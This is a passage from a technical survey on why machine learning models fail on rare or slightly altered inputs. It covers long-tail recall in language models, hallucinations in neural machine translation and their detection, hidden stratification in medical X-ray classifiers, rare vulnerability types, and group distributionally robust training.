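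Larger models are still less accurate on rare subjects than on popular ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) asked models to write at length about subjects of varying popularity and scored the accuracy of the text from 0 to 1. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones. Giving them search results from Wikipedia improved their English texts on rare subjects, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

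Text about rare subjects is also harder for models to predict. *TailNLG* (2026) classifies subjects as common or rare by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. London, for example, counts as common and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel as rare. The models it tested had higher perplexity on text about rare subjects, meaning they gave the actual words a lower probability.

Badhe and colleagues collect several proposed reasons why training favours common facts. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of text, so a fact's average contribution to the adjustments is proportional to how often it appears. A fact that appears once gets one small adjustment, which later adjustments for other material may undo. Models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, which seems to harm rare ones most. Finally, a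 generic guess sometimes reduces the loss more than the true answer does. For instance, a model that has learned little about a person from eighteenth-century France may do best by predicting that the person was a peasant.

Most of the evidence that rarity makes facts harder to learn is correlational, and rare facts also differ from common ones in other ways. For example, a question with a famous answer is easier to guess. Some failures on rare subjects also have little to do with recall. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

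### Combining rare pieces

The number of rare kinds of input depends on how inputs are grouped. Sequences of three handwritten digits can form 1,000 combinations, and a modest training set will lack many of them, but they all use the same ten digits. A model that can recognise the digits and combine them does not need to see every combination.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) developed this point into a theorem in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. In their setting, each example contains a few features from a long list, many of them rare, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that a model fitted as closely as possible to its training data can often recover the weight of a feature it has seen only once. For a test example that combines $t$ such features, the expected loss is at most about $\sigma^2 t$, where $\sigma^2$ is here the variance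 of the random error in the training answers. If the variance is 0.01, a test example with three such features has an expected loss of at most about 0.03, even if those features never appeared together in training.

The model in the theorem is linear, so it combines features automatically. To test whether neural networks also do this, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add the digits shown in three pictures. Some digits were much rarer than others in training, and 9 was the rarest. A network that processed each picture separately and then combined the results did well on test cases containing a 9, most of which were combinations absent from training. A network that processed all three pictures as a single input performed significantly worse.

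The researchers then added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each kind of character appearing once in training. Networks of the separate design could handle a test example with two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. When the researchers discouraged memorisation by penalising large parameters, performance fell.

These experiments weaken the inference that a model will get an input wrong because it has never seen that input. A Good-Turing estimate that counts each whole combination as a separate kind will exaggerate how much of the input is unfamiliar. In a similar case from Belinkov and Bisk's results, charCNN learned to translate shuffled words whose exact letter orders had mostly never occurred in its training text.

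The objection does not contradict Feldman's account of memorisation, because the network has to learn the rare pieces before it can combine them. It is also limited, because the result depended on a network design that matched the structure of the task, and adding digits is far simpler than translating a sentence. Nor does it apply to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which cannot be worked out by combining pieces.

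### Poor fit on frequent contexts

Frequent material can also be hard to learn. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took runs of tokens from the training text of the Pythia models and counted which token followed each run at every occurrence. He compared these counts with the models' predictions using *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

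Many of the worst matches involved contexts that occur only once or twice, but Izzo doesn't regard most of these as failures. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the training text, so the counts give all the probability to the word that followed it. A good model should spread its prediction over many words, so its distance from the counts will be close to 1. Judged by this distance alone, models would show a strong link between rarity and poor fit, mostly because the counts for rare contexts are based on so few occurrences.

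The surprising cases were contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times. Among these, the largest model fitted worst where the training text contained many different continuations. The rank correlation between the spread of the continuations and the distance was 0.81. One example is a line of Java code that declares a text variable, cut off just before the variable's name. This context occurs 14,151 times and has a distance of 0.79. The real continuations are spread as widely as about 310 equally likely tokens, while the model's prediction is spread as widely as about 1,000, so a program that sampled from the model would choose unusual names too often.

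An unusual variable name is seldom a serious error. The developers of Pythia also set the largest model's starting parameters incorrectly, which may have harmed its training. Even so, a lack of examples can't explain a poor fit after 14,151 of them. Among frequent contexts with many continuations, the fit was better for longer contexts. Izzo suggests that this is due to the architecture, since a transformer may be able to express a wider range of predictions when its input is longer.

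## Why a small change to a sentence can produce a wholly wrong translation

A shortage of training examples can explain why a model gets a rare input wrong, but not why the error is sometimes so large. A person who can't make out one word can usually still translate the rest of the sentence, whereas a neural system may get the whole sentence wrong. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal et al., 2023) gives an example from an English–Chinese system with 18 million training pairs. The system correctly translated a passage saying that the organisation Republicans Abroad was not holding an election of its own. After the researchers deleted five letters, leaving "Repulicans", "ar", "runing", "simila" and "o", it produced a statement that administrators may keep or delete comments.

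### Kinds of hallucination

A *hallucination under perturbation* occurs when a small change to the source sentence causes a drastic change in the translation. A *natural hallucination* is a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered sentence. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Vikas Raunak, Arul Menezes and Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt of Microsoft distinguish two types of natural hallucination. A *detached* hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source, as when a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections came out as a speech that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An *oscillatory* hallucination repeats itself, as when a sentence about reaching an output of 30 million pizzas became a string of phrases such as "has been in the same position as the us".

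Researchers still use these types. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala, adds degrees of detachment to them. But hallucination has no standard definition, as *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) points out, so the "hallucination rates" in two studies may measure different things.

### Memorised sentences and one extra word

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt suspected that models are most likely to hallucinate on altered versions of sentences they have memorised. To test this, they trained ten small transformers on German–English TED talks, each on a random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs. This let them estimate each pair's memorisation value, which is how much better models do on an example when it was in their training set. Feldman's definition uses accuracy, but a sentence has many correct translations, so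 they used chrF, which scores how much a translation overlaps with its reference in short runs of letters. On average, about six of the ten models had trained on a given pair and four had not, so each value is a rough estimate.

The researchers took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words in turn to the start of every sentence. They scored the overlap between translations from 0 to 1 and counted a result as a hallucination if it met two conditions. The translation of the original sentence had to score above 0.09 against the reference translation, which excluded sentences the model couldn't translate at all. The translation of the altered sentence had to score below 0.01 against the translation of the original, meaning the two had almost nothing in common.

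| Measure used for memorisation | Memorised sentences that failed | Random sentences that failed | Failed insertions, memorised | Failed insertions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

With 30 words and 100 sentences, there were at most 3,000 insertions, so when chrF was used to rank pairs, at least one insertion in seven ruined the translation of a memorised sentence. The gap is much smaller with exact match, which is a crude way to rank pairs because it counts only reproductions of the whole reference.

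Part of the gap follows from how the researchers measured memorisation. A high value means that models trained without the pair score badly on it, so a model that fails to recognise the sentence once a word is inserted should do about as badly. One highly memorised pair translates "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Its value is 0.94, so models trained without it scored at most 0.06. If a model switched from "gobble" to "yum" after the insertion, the result could count as a hallucination even though "yum" is a good translation. Because the criterion was overlap alone, some of the 51 failures may be harmless.

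The published examples mostly suggest that the memorised pairs are not simply bad pairs, with references that no model could have worked out from the source. They include "even plus even gives you even" and "they insisted that i was lying", both reasonable translations of the German. A pair that was wrong had a value of only 0.08. Its German side means "and we had no idea where he was", and its English side is "it looks like the technological problem is solved". However, a handful of examples can't show how many of the hundred were faulty.

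The experiment also doesn't establish that rarity caused the failures. Several of the memorised sentences look unusual because they repeat a word or phrase, but the researchers did not count how many similar sentences the training data contained. A direct test would add similar sentences to the training data and check whether the hallucinations stopped. The researchers proposed adding such sentences as a remedy but did not try it.

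### Corrupted training pairs

To explain natural hallucinations, the same researchers deliberately corrupted the training data. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs, arranged in four patterns, to the 160,000 pairs from the talks. The added pairs made up about 12% of the total. They then translated 21 test sentences from German and checked the results by hand.

| Added pairs | Result on the 21 test sentences | BLEU on ordinary talks |
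|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| 21,000 sources that share 21 unrelated translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data | 33.26 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 34.03 |
| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced | 33.89 |

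The models had seen the test sentences before only in the last two patterns, where those sentences were the repeated sources. When many sources shared a few translations, the model learned to give those translations to new sentences. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When one source had a thousand translations, the source didn't help the model predict any of them, and the model produced repeated stock phrases instead. The effects were weaker from English to German, with 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations for the first three patterns.

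BLEU scores on ordinary talks barely changed, although one training pair in eight or nine was nonsense. The added source sentences came from a different collection of texts, so the damage mostly affected kinds of sentences that were not in the ordinary test set. On the 21 test sentences, BLEU against correct references fell from 20.59 to about 13 for the first two patterns and to below 1 for the others.

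This shows that such patterns can cause hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that real training data contains enough of them to matter. In the large systems studied, more than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. The same toxic text appeared for different source sentences and across models of different sizes. The researchers found exact copies of it among the reference translations in the web collections that the training data came from.

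Errors of this kind can spread because developers often train new systems on the output of older ones. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt used an automatic detector to estimate how many of the 160,000 pairs were hallucinations. It flagged 41 in the original data, 120 after a model trained on clean data retranslated the sources, and 688 when that model's training data included the shared translations.

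### How the decoder uses the source

A decoder can often continue a translation fluently from only the words it has already written, as a language model does without a source sentence. This may explain why hallucinations are so severe. If a small change to the source makes the encoder's output unfamiliar, the decoder may keep writing fluent text while using little of the source, so the size of the error depends little on the size of the change.

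Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. During training, the decoder receives the correct preceding words, but in use it receives the words it has already produced, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wang and Sennrich in which a training method that addresses the mismatch reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text.

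Attention weights, which determine how strongly the decoder draws on each source token, offer some support for this account. In the experiment with inserted words, the weights were less spread out for memorised sentences than for random ones, with an average entropy of 1.85 compared with 2.70. The last source token, often a full stop or end marker, received 35% of the attention in memorised sentences and 25% in random ones. But attention can't spread far in a short sentence, so differences in length might explain part of this.

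Xu and colleagues tested the account more directly. They traced each token of a translation back through the network and divided the credit for it between the source tokens $x_i$ and the translated tokens $y_j$ that came before it. At each step $t$ the shares add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

Researchers collected 2,200 hallucinations that followed misspellings, changes of capitalisation or inserted words, and compared them with the translations of the unaltered sentences. The source sentence's share of influence on the output was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, whereas it would have been lower if the decoder had stopped drawing on the source. An earlier study had found a lower share, but its hallucinations were artificial, because the experimenters had forced the decoder to start from random words.

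When the model hallucinated, the decoder still used the source, but it kept using the same part. In a normal translation, the credit shifts from one source token to another as the translation proceeds, whereas in the hallucinations it went to a small group of tokens, mostly near the start of the sentence, and hardly shifted.

Xu and colleagues used the same pattern to identify natural hallucinations, building a small classifier from it and training it on about 1,000 artificial cases. Given one natural hallucination and one other translation, the classifier ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 91% of the time for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese. These figures fell to 77% and 80% without the measure of how little the credit shifts.

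The translation system's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its output, was no better than guessing at detecting hallucinations. It was often low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. However, *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports that the same measure was the best detector overall in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022).

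All this evidence is about symptoms, not causes. Relying on the same few source tokens might cause the model to hallucinate, or unfamiliar encoder output might cause both. Human labels can't settle this either. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* acknowledges that professional translators can establish that an output is unrelated to its source, but not that the model was detached from the source while generating it.

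### One missing character

Deleting a single character from a sentence can make its translation wholly wrong. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, trained character-level transformers on United Nations documents in English and Chinese. They selected test sentences that the models translated well, with a sentence-level BLEU above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then deleted each character in turn and, in a separate test, each word. When the score fell below 0.1, they inspected the translation by hand.

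An error counted as severe if the translation was unrelated to the source, omitted much of it, or was not readable text in the target language. Cases where only the damaged word was wrong, such as "occupational ethics" for "occupational heath", did not count.

| Direction | Training pairs | Severe errors, one character deleted | Severe errors, one word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 1 million | 18 of 14,722 (0.12%) | 8 of 2,521 (0.32%) |
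| English to Chinese | 10 million | 33 of 30,079 (0.11%) | 9 of 4,945 (0.18%) |
| Chinese to English | 1 million | 6 of 11,093 (0.05%) | 8 of 6,666 (0.12%) |
| Chinese to English | 10 million | 1 of 14,031 (0.007%) | 10 of 8,461 (0.12%) |

In one case, removing the "M" from "Maternal breastfeeding" produced a Chinese phrase about financing United Nations peacekeeping.

These rates are per deletion, and each sentence has many characters that can be deleted. The 14,722 deletions for the smaller English–Chinese model came from 351 sentences. If its 18 severe errors all occurred in different sentences, about one sentence in twenty contained a character whose deletion ruined the translation.

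With ten times as much training data, the English–Chinese model lost 0.16 BLEU per deleted character instead of 0.11, but it made severe errors about as often. Shi and colleagues infer that severe errors are a different phenomenon from ordinary mistranslation. This is plausible, though most of the comparisons rest on ten errors or fewer.

The training data affected the type of error. In the character test, all 33 severe errors by the larger English–Chinese model were failures to produce readable Chinese, often because it copied English words. Its training data contained many Chinese sentences with untranslated English names. When the researchers removed such sentences from the smaller training set and retrained the model, errors of this type disappeared.

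### Wrong numbers, wrong units and missing content

A translation that is almost entirely correct can also be dangerous. In *SALTED*, Raunak and colleagues built detectors for seven faults: wrong physical units, currencies, large-number words, web addresses and numerical values, plus missing content and hallucinations.

The unit detector uses a table of permitted translations. If the English contains "feet" after a number, the German must contain "Fuß" or another permitted form. In the first version, only 72% of the flagged cases were real errors, because the detector also flagged idioms such as "missed by a mile". Requiring a number before the unit raised this to 94%. After further corrections to the table, all 100 flagged cases that the researchers checked were real errors. The detector for missing content uses another program to match source words with words in the translation, and flags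 a sentence if too many source words have no match.

Raunak and colleagues used these detectors to count errors for a million sentences in their comparison of English–German systems. Standard filtering of the training data lowered BLEU but reduced several kinds of error. The comparison also included a third system, whose training data they had filtered with the detectors.

| Measure | No filter | Standard filter | Filter built from the detectors |
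|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| COMET | 42.05 | 38.12 | 45.79 |
| Missing content | 742 | 309 | 365 |
| Hallucinations | 37 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong units | 141 | 151 | 126 |
| Wrong numerical values | 1,000 | 503 | 429 |

The filter built from the detectors removed nearly as many omissions as the standard one and gave the best average scores. The standard filter's count of zero hallucinations may be too low, because the detector only catches repetition within an output or across outputs. It misses a fluent, unrelated translation that occurs only once.

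Filtering hardly reduced unit errors. Raunak and colleagues note that systems can learn from human translations to turn "10 miles" into "16 km". A system that learned to change the unit but not to convert the number would turn 6 feet into 6 metres. The researchers also made new test sentences by swapping units, for instance changing the length of a plesiosaur's tooth from 43 mm to 43 feet. Among 204,029 such sentences, the detector found 4,503 unit errors, or 2.2%.

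Scoring sentences one at a time may not reveal these errors either. A reference-free version of COMET gave 8.73 to a German translation that told children to stay "sechs Meter" (six metres) apart, and 6.00 to the same translation with the correct "sechs Fuß" (six feet). Unit errors were still easy to reduce. Further training on a mixture that included 10,000 synthetic sentence pairs with correct units cut them from 19 to 4 in 100,000 translations, while BLEU rose only from 31.4 to 31.6.

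### How often multilingual systems hallucinate

Guerreiro and colleagues measured natural hallucinations in the M2M family of models and in SMaLL100, a small model derived from the largest M2M model. The M2M family covers 100 languages and was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs. They tested translation between English and 32 other languages, in both directions, and grouped the directions by how much training data was available. The table gives the mean percentage of translations flagged as hallucinations, with the median in brackets.

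| Model | Parameters | Little data | Moderate data | Much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.33 billion | 2.352 (0.57) | 0.055 (0.02) | 0.005 (0.00) |
| M2M, small | 0.418 billion | 15.20 (2.86) | 0.254 (0.05) | 0.025 (0.00) |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53 (1.42) | 0.110 (0.00) | 0.010 (0.00) |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.22 (2.19) | 0.034 (0.00) | 0.000 (0.00) |

The largest model had no flagged translations in the ten language directions with the most data, but in the directions with the least data, an average of 11% were flagged. The median for that group was only 2.19%, so a few directions with very high rates account for much of the average. Translations out of English were flagged more often than translations into English (6.2% against 1.8% for the small M2M model). Medical texts did not have consistently higher rates than Wikipedia texts.

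SMaLL100's decoder has only three layers, compared with twelve in the M2M models. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that this forces it to rely more on the encoder, which would fit the idea that a strong decoder can produce text that departs from the source. But SMaLL100's training data was also more evenly balanced between languages, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The evidence is also partly circular, because one of the study's two detectors flags translations that draw unusually little on the source. That detector might miss hallucinations like those Xu and colleagues studied, which did not have this property.

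Guerreiro and colleagues also misspelled words, changed capitalisation and inserted words in sentences that every system had translated reasonably well. In the five translation directions with the most data, only SMaLL100 hallucinated. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT had a hallucination rate of 0.059% for languages with little data and 0.183% for those with a moderate amount. Across all the systems, the quality of the original translation was a very poor predictor of whether an altered version would fail.

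ChatGPT failed differently. It often answered in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate, in one case on the grounds that the sentence was in English. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another answer, so they were low-probability outputs for altered sentences that the model could usually translate.

### Language models as translators

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, translate 500,000 English news sentences into each of five languages. Using an automatic score of similarity in meaning, they flagged 0.127% of the translations as hallucinations. The rate ranged from about 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. Between 58% and 86% of the flagged translations, depending on the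 language, were oscillatory, meaning that they wrongly repeated words or phrases.

The paper's figures don't support its opening claim that systems based on language models are at higher risk of hallucination. The conventional system NLLB had an average hallucination rate of 1.743%, nearly fourteen times that of ALMA, which is based on a language model. Most of that difference comes from Chinese, and without Chinese, NLLB's rate is between three and four times ALMA's.

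Native speakers confirmed that 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones contained severe errors. The rates depend heavily on the hallucination score threshold, however. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise ALMA's average rate from 0.127% to 1.067%, though more of the added cases would be doubtful.

Tang and colleagues found that the model mostly failed on different sentences in different languages. Of the 2,178 development sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, at most 17 did so in any one other language. They conclude that no strong features of the source sentences trigger hallucinations across languages. Yet if failures in different languages were independent, we would expect Chinese and Icelandic to share fewer than two of these sentences, but they shared 16. Some sentences are therefore riskier than others in several languages, even though most failures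 depend on the language pair. Quotation marks, web addresses and capital letters raised the risk in some languages but not in others.

Further training removed most of the hallucinations. Tang and colleagues collected the model's hallucinations, paired each with a better translation, and trained the model to prefer the better one. This lowered the average hallucination rate to 0.005%, but the average COMET score didn't reflect the improvement and fell slightly, from 81.8 to 81.6.

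More recent work has concentrated on failures that older systems rarely had. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *instruction detachment*, which means translating into the wrong language or not translating at all, from *source detachment*, which means adding or omitting content (both explained in Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*). *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) likewise counts refusals and irrelevant text as hallucinations. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a set of test questions into other languages, gives an example of a translated question that included an answer, "Honolulu, Quincy".

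Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, found similar faults in commercial use. They deliberately collected reported problems and low-scoring translations, so their counts don't give a failure rate. Among the low-scoring translations, most of the faults were refusals or added explanations, which a reader would notice. Small additions are harder to spot. One English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed it to North Korea. One of their detectors flags only runs of at least two or three translated words with no counterpart in the source, because flagging every unmatched word would raise too many false alarms. As a result, it can't catch a single added word.

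## Groups of inputs that a high mean hides

Raunak and colleagues' unit detector checks only sentences with a unit after a number, so it can expose a weakness that barely affects the average score. Evaluators can likewise test any group of inputs separately, such as patients with one kind of fracture, programs with one kind of flaw, or messages in one dialect.

### Accuracy by group

A *group* is a subset of inputs with a common property. The accuracy in group $g$ is the share of its cases that the model gets right:

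$$\text{acc}_g = P(h(x)=y \mid x \in g)$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups that the evaluator has defined. If every input belongs to exactly one group, mean accuracy is $\sum_g s_g\,\text{acc}_g$, where $s_g$ is the share of inputs in group $g$ and $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group.

Suppose a model is 40% accurate on a group that makes up 1% of cases and 98% accurate on the rest. Its mean accuracy is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 98% = 97.4%. A model with 98% accuracy everywhere would score only 0.6 points higher. On a test set of 1,000 cases, scores like these have a standard error of about half a point, so the test could not reliably tell the two models apart. Yet the small group produces 23% of the first model's errors. Even if the first model failed on every case in the group, its mean accuracy would still be 97.0%.

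Reporting accuracy by group helps only if the test set has enough cases from each group. A random test set of 1,000 would contain about ten from this group, and four right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy between 12% and 74%. CVaR can be computed without defining groups, but with right-or-wrong scores it depends only on mean accuracy, so it wouldn't reveal this group.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the inputs. Splitting a group can lower it but never raise it, because the model's accuracy on at least one of the parts must be no higher than its accuracy on the whole group. Two models' worst-group accuracies are therefore comparable only if the groups are the same.

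### Hidden stratification in medical images

Medical image classifiers usually learn from broad labels such as "fracture" or "abnormal", each of which covers cases that look different and carry different risks. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term *hidden stratification* for important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. They examined three collections of X-rays for which a radiologist had labelled some of the subgroups.

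| X-rays | Measure | All cases | Weaker subgroups | Stronger subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, Royal Adelaide Hospital | Sensitivity to hip fractures | 98.1% | Cervical 91.1%, subtle 90.0% | Pertrochanteric 99.7% |
| Bones and joints, MURA | AUC for any abnormality | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease 0.76 | Metal implants 0.98 |
| Chest, CXR-14 | AUC for pneumothorax | 0.87 | No chest drain 0.77 | Chest drain 0.94 |

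Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the classifier detects. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The hip fracture classifier had an overall AUC of 0.994, but it missed 8.9% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, compared with 1.9% of all fractures. This gap appeared only in sensitivity at the threshold chosen for use; the AUCs of the subgroups did not differ significantly.

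The problem with the chest X-rays is more serious. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. The drain is a *spurious correlation*, a clue that often accompanies the right answer but isn't part of what defines it. Among the images that the classifier labeled as pneumothorax, it was right for 90% of those with a drain and 60% of those without.

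Patients without a drain are the ones who most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. They were a minority of the pneumothorax cases in the test set but would be the majority in a hospital using the classifier to find new cases. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small, untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and that radiologists often miss them too. At least one later classifier performed about equally well in every subgroup its testers checked, so the gap is not inevitable.

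The MURA results also count against rarity as a general explanation for poor performance. The classifier had its highest AUC on metal implants, which appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, and its lowest on degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43%. Joint disease is harder to see on an X-ray than metal, and the original labels marked only 60% of joint disease cases as abnormal, so the classifier learned from many mislabeled examples.

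To test the effect of rarity directly, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for its 20 broad classes, each of which contains five kinds of picture. They then removed three quarters of the training pictures of one kind.

| Kind removed | Accuracy on that kind | Accuracy on its broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% to 64% | 69% to 65% |
| Mountains | 90% to 71% | 87% to 82% |

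In this experiment, making a group rarer lowered its accuracy, while accuracy on the broad class fell by only a fraction as much. Mislabeling a quarter of a group's pictures had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 5 points for dolphins and 17 points for mountains. The experiment covers only two groups, but it shows that rarity and bad labels can each cause an accuracy gap.

### Rare types of software vulnerability

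A related gap occurs when some correct answers are rare. TreeVul is a classifier that reads a security patch and predicts which type of vulnerability it fixes. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 6,541 patches with 113 vulnerability types. The six most common types account for almost half of the patches, and the rest are spread across the other 107.

TreeVul's overall accuracy was 73.1%, but it was 87.0% on patches of common types and 60.6% on patches of rare types, with each group making up roughly half of the test set. The whole collection has 6 common types and 107 rare ones, though the test set may not contain all 107. The rare types include 14 of the 25 on a 2022 list of the most dangerous types.

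Accuracy for a single rare type is much less certain, because it may be based on only a few patches. TreeVul correctly classified 88.5% of patches for a common web vulnerability but only 11.1% of those for incorrect authorisation, which makes up 1.3% of the collection. The 11.1% could well be one patch out of nine. For another rare type, TreeVul classified 42.8% of patches correctly and assigned 14.3% to each of four wrong types, which fits a total of seven patches, three of them classified correctly.

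When Zhou and colleagues divided the test set into ten parts by how frequent the types were, accuracy was between 80% and 98% in the four parts with the most frequent types and between 31% and 73% in the other six, though it did not fall steadily as types became rarer. The gap between common and rare cases was larger in relative terms when models had to revise code in response to a reviewer's comments. CodeBERT, a language model for code, produced exactly the right revision in 17.7% of the common cases and 5.0% of the rare ones. Its score was 254% higher on common cases, which the paper's abstract incorrectly describes as performing 254% worse on rare ones.

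### Training on the worst group

Standard training minimises the mean loss, so a group with 1% of the examples gets only 1% of the weight. This may be why models are less accurate on small groups. If so, minimising the loss on the worst group instead should remove the difference in accuracy.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which chooses the parameters $\theta$ by

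$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where $\hat{P}_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group with a high loss, then adjusts the parameters by an amount proportional to that weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time, but someone has to label the group of every training example.

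The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures but wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land.

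They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the smallest group, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" often appear when the second sentence contradicts the first, so the smallest group is the pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

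| Dataset and set-up | Mean loss: average | Mean loss: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
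| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

In the standard set-up, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets. The networks had enough parameters to fit almost every training example, and training accuracy was at least 99% even in the worst group. When the loss on every example is close to zero, the mean and the maximum are too, so training on either objective changes the network little. The gap arises because a network that perfectly fits the 56 training images of waterbirds on land still fails on many new images of them.

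In this set-up, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 17 points on Waterbirds, rose only slightly on MultiNLI and did not rise on CelebA, although Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement. Both networks fitted every Waterbirds training picture, so the objective can apparently affect which of many perfect fits training reaches.

Group DRO worked much better with strong *regularisation*, which keeps a network from fitting its training data completely. One form is a penalty on large parameters. The researchers made this penalty 10,000 times as strong as usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Another form is to stop training early, which they did after a single pass through the pictures. A network that can't fit all its training data makes some errors on it, and the objective influences which groups those errors fall in. With the strong penalty, the network trained on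 mean loss got only 35.7% of the training pictures right in the worst Waterbirds group, while the group DRO network got 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between accuracy on training pictures and accuracy on new ones.

These results only partly support the claim that training on mean loss causes the gaps. With the same data and the same strong regularisation penalty, changing the objective raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 21.3% to 84.6%, so the mean objective caused most of the gap in that set-up. But networks that satisfy both objectives almost perfectly can still fail on a small group, so poor generalisation from few examples is also a cause. With mean loss, regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, as one would expect from Feldman's long-tail theory when a network can no longer memorise rare examples.

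Reweighting can't supply information that is missing from the training data, but the small groups in these datasets have much in common with the large ones. The Waterbirds training set has about 1,000 pictures of waterbirds over water, from which the network can learn what waterbirds look like. Giving extra weight to the 56 pictures of waterbirds over land may train it to rely on the bird instead of the background.

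Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO and achieved much of the same gain on images. With the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for mean loss, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than mean loss (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the group weights in advance, so it can give too much weight to a small group that is easy to fit.

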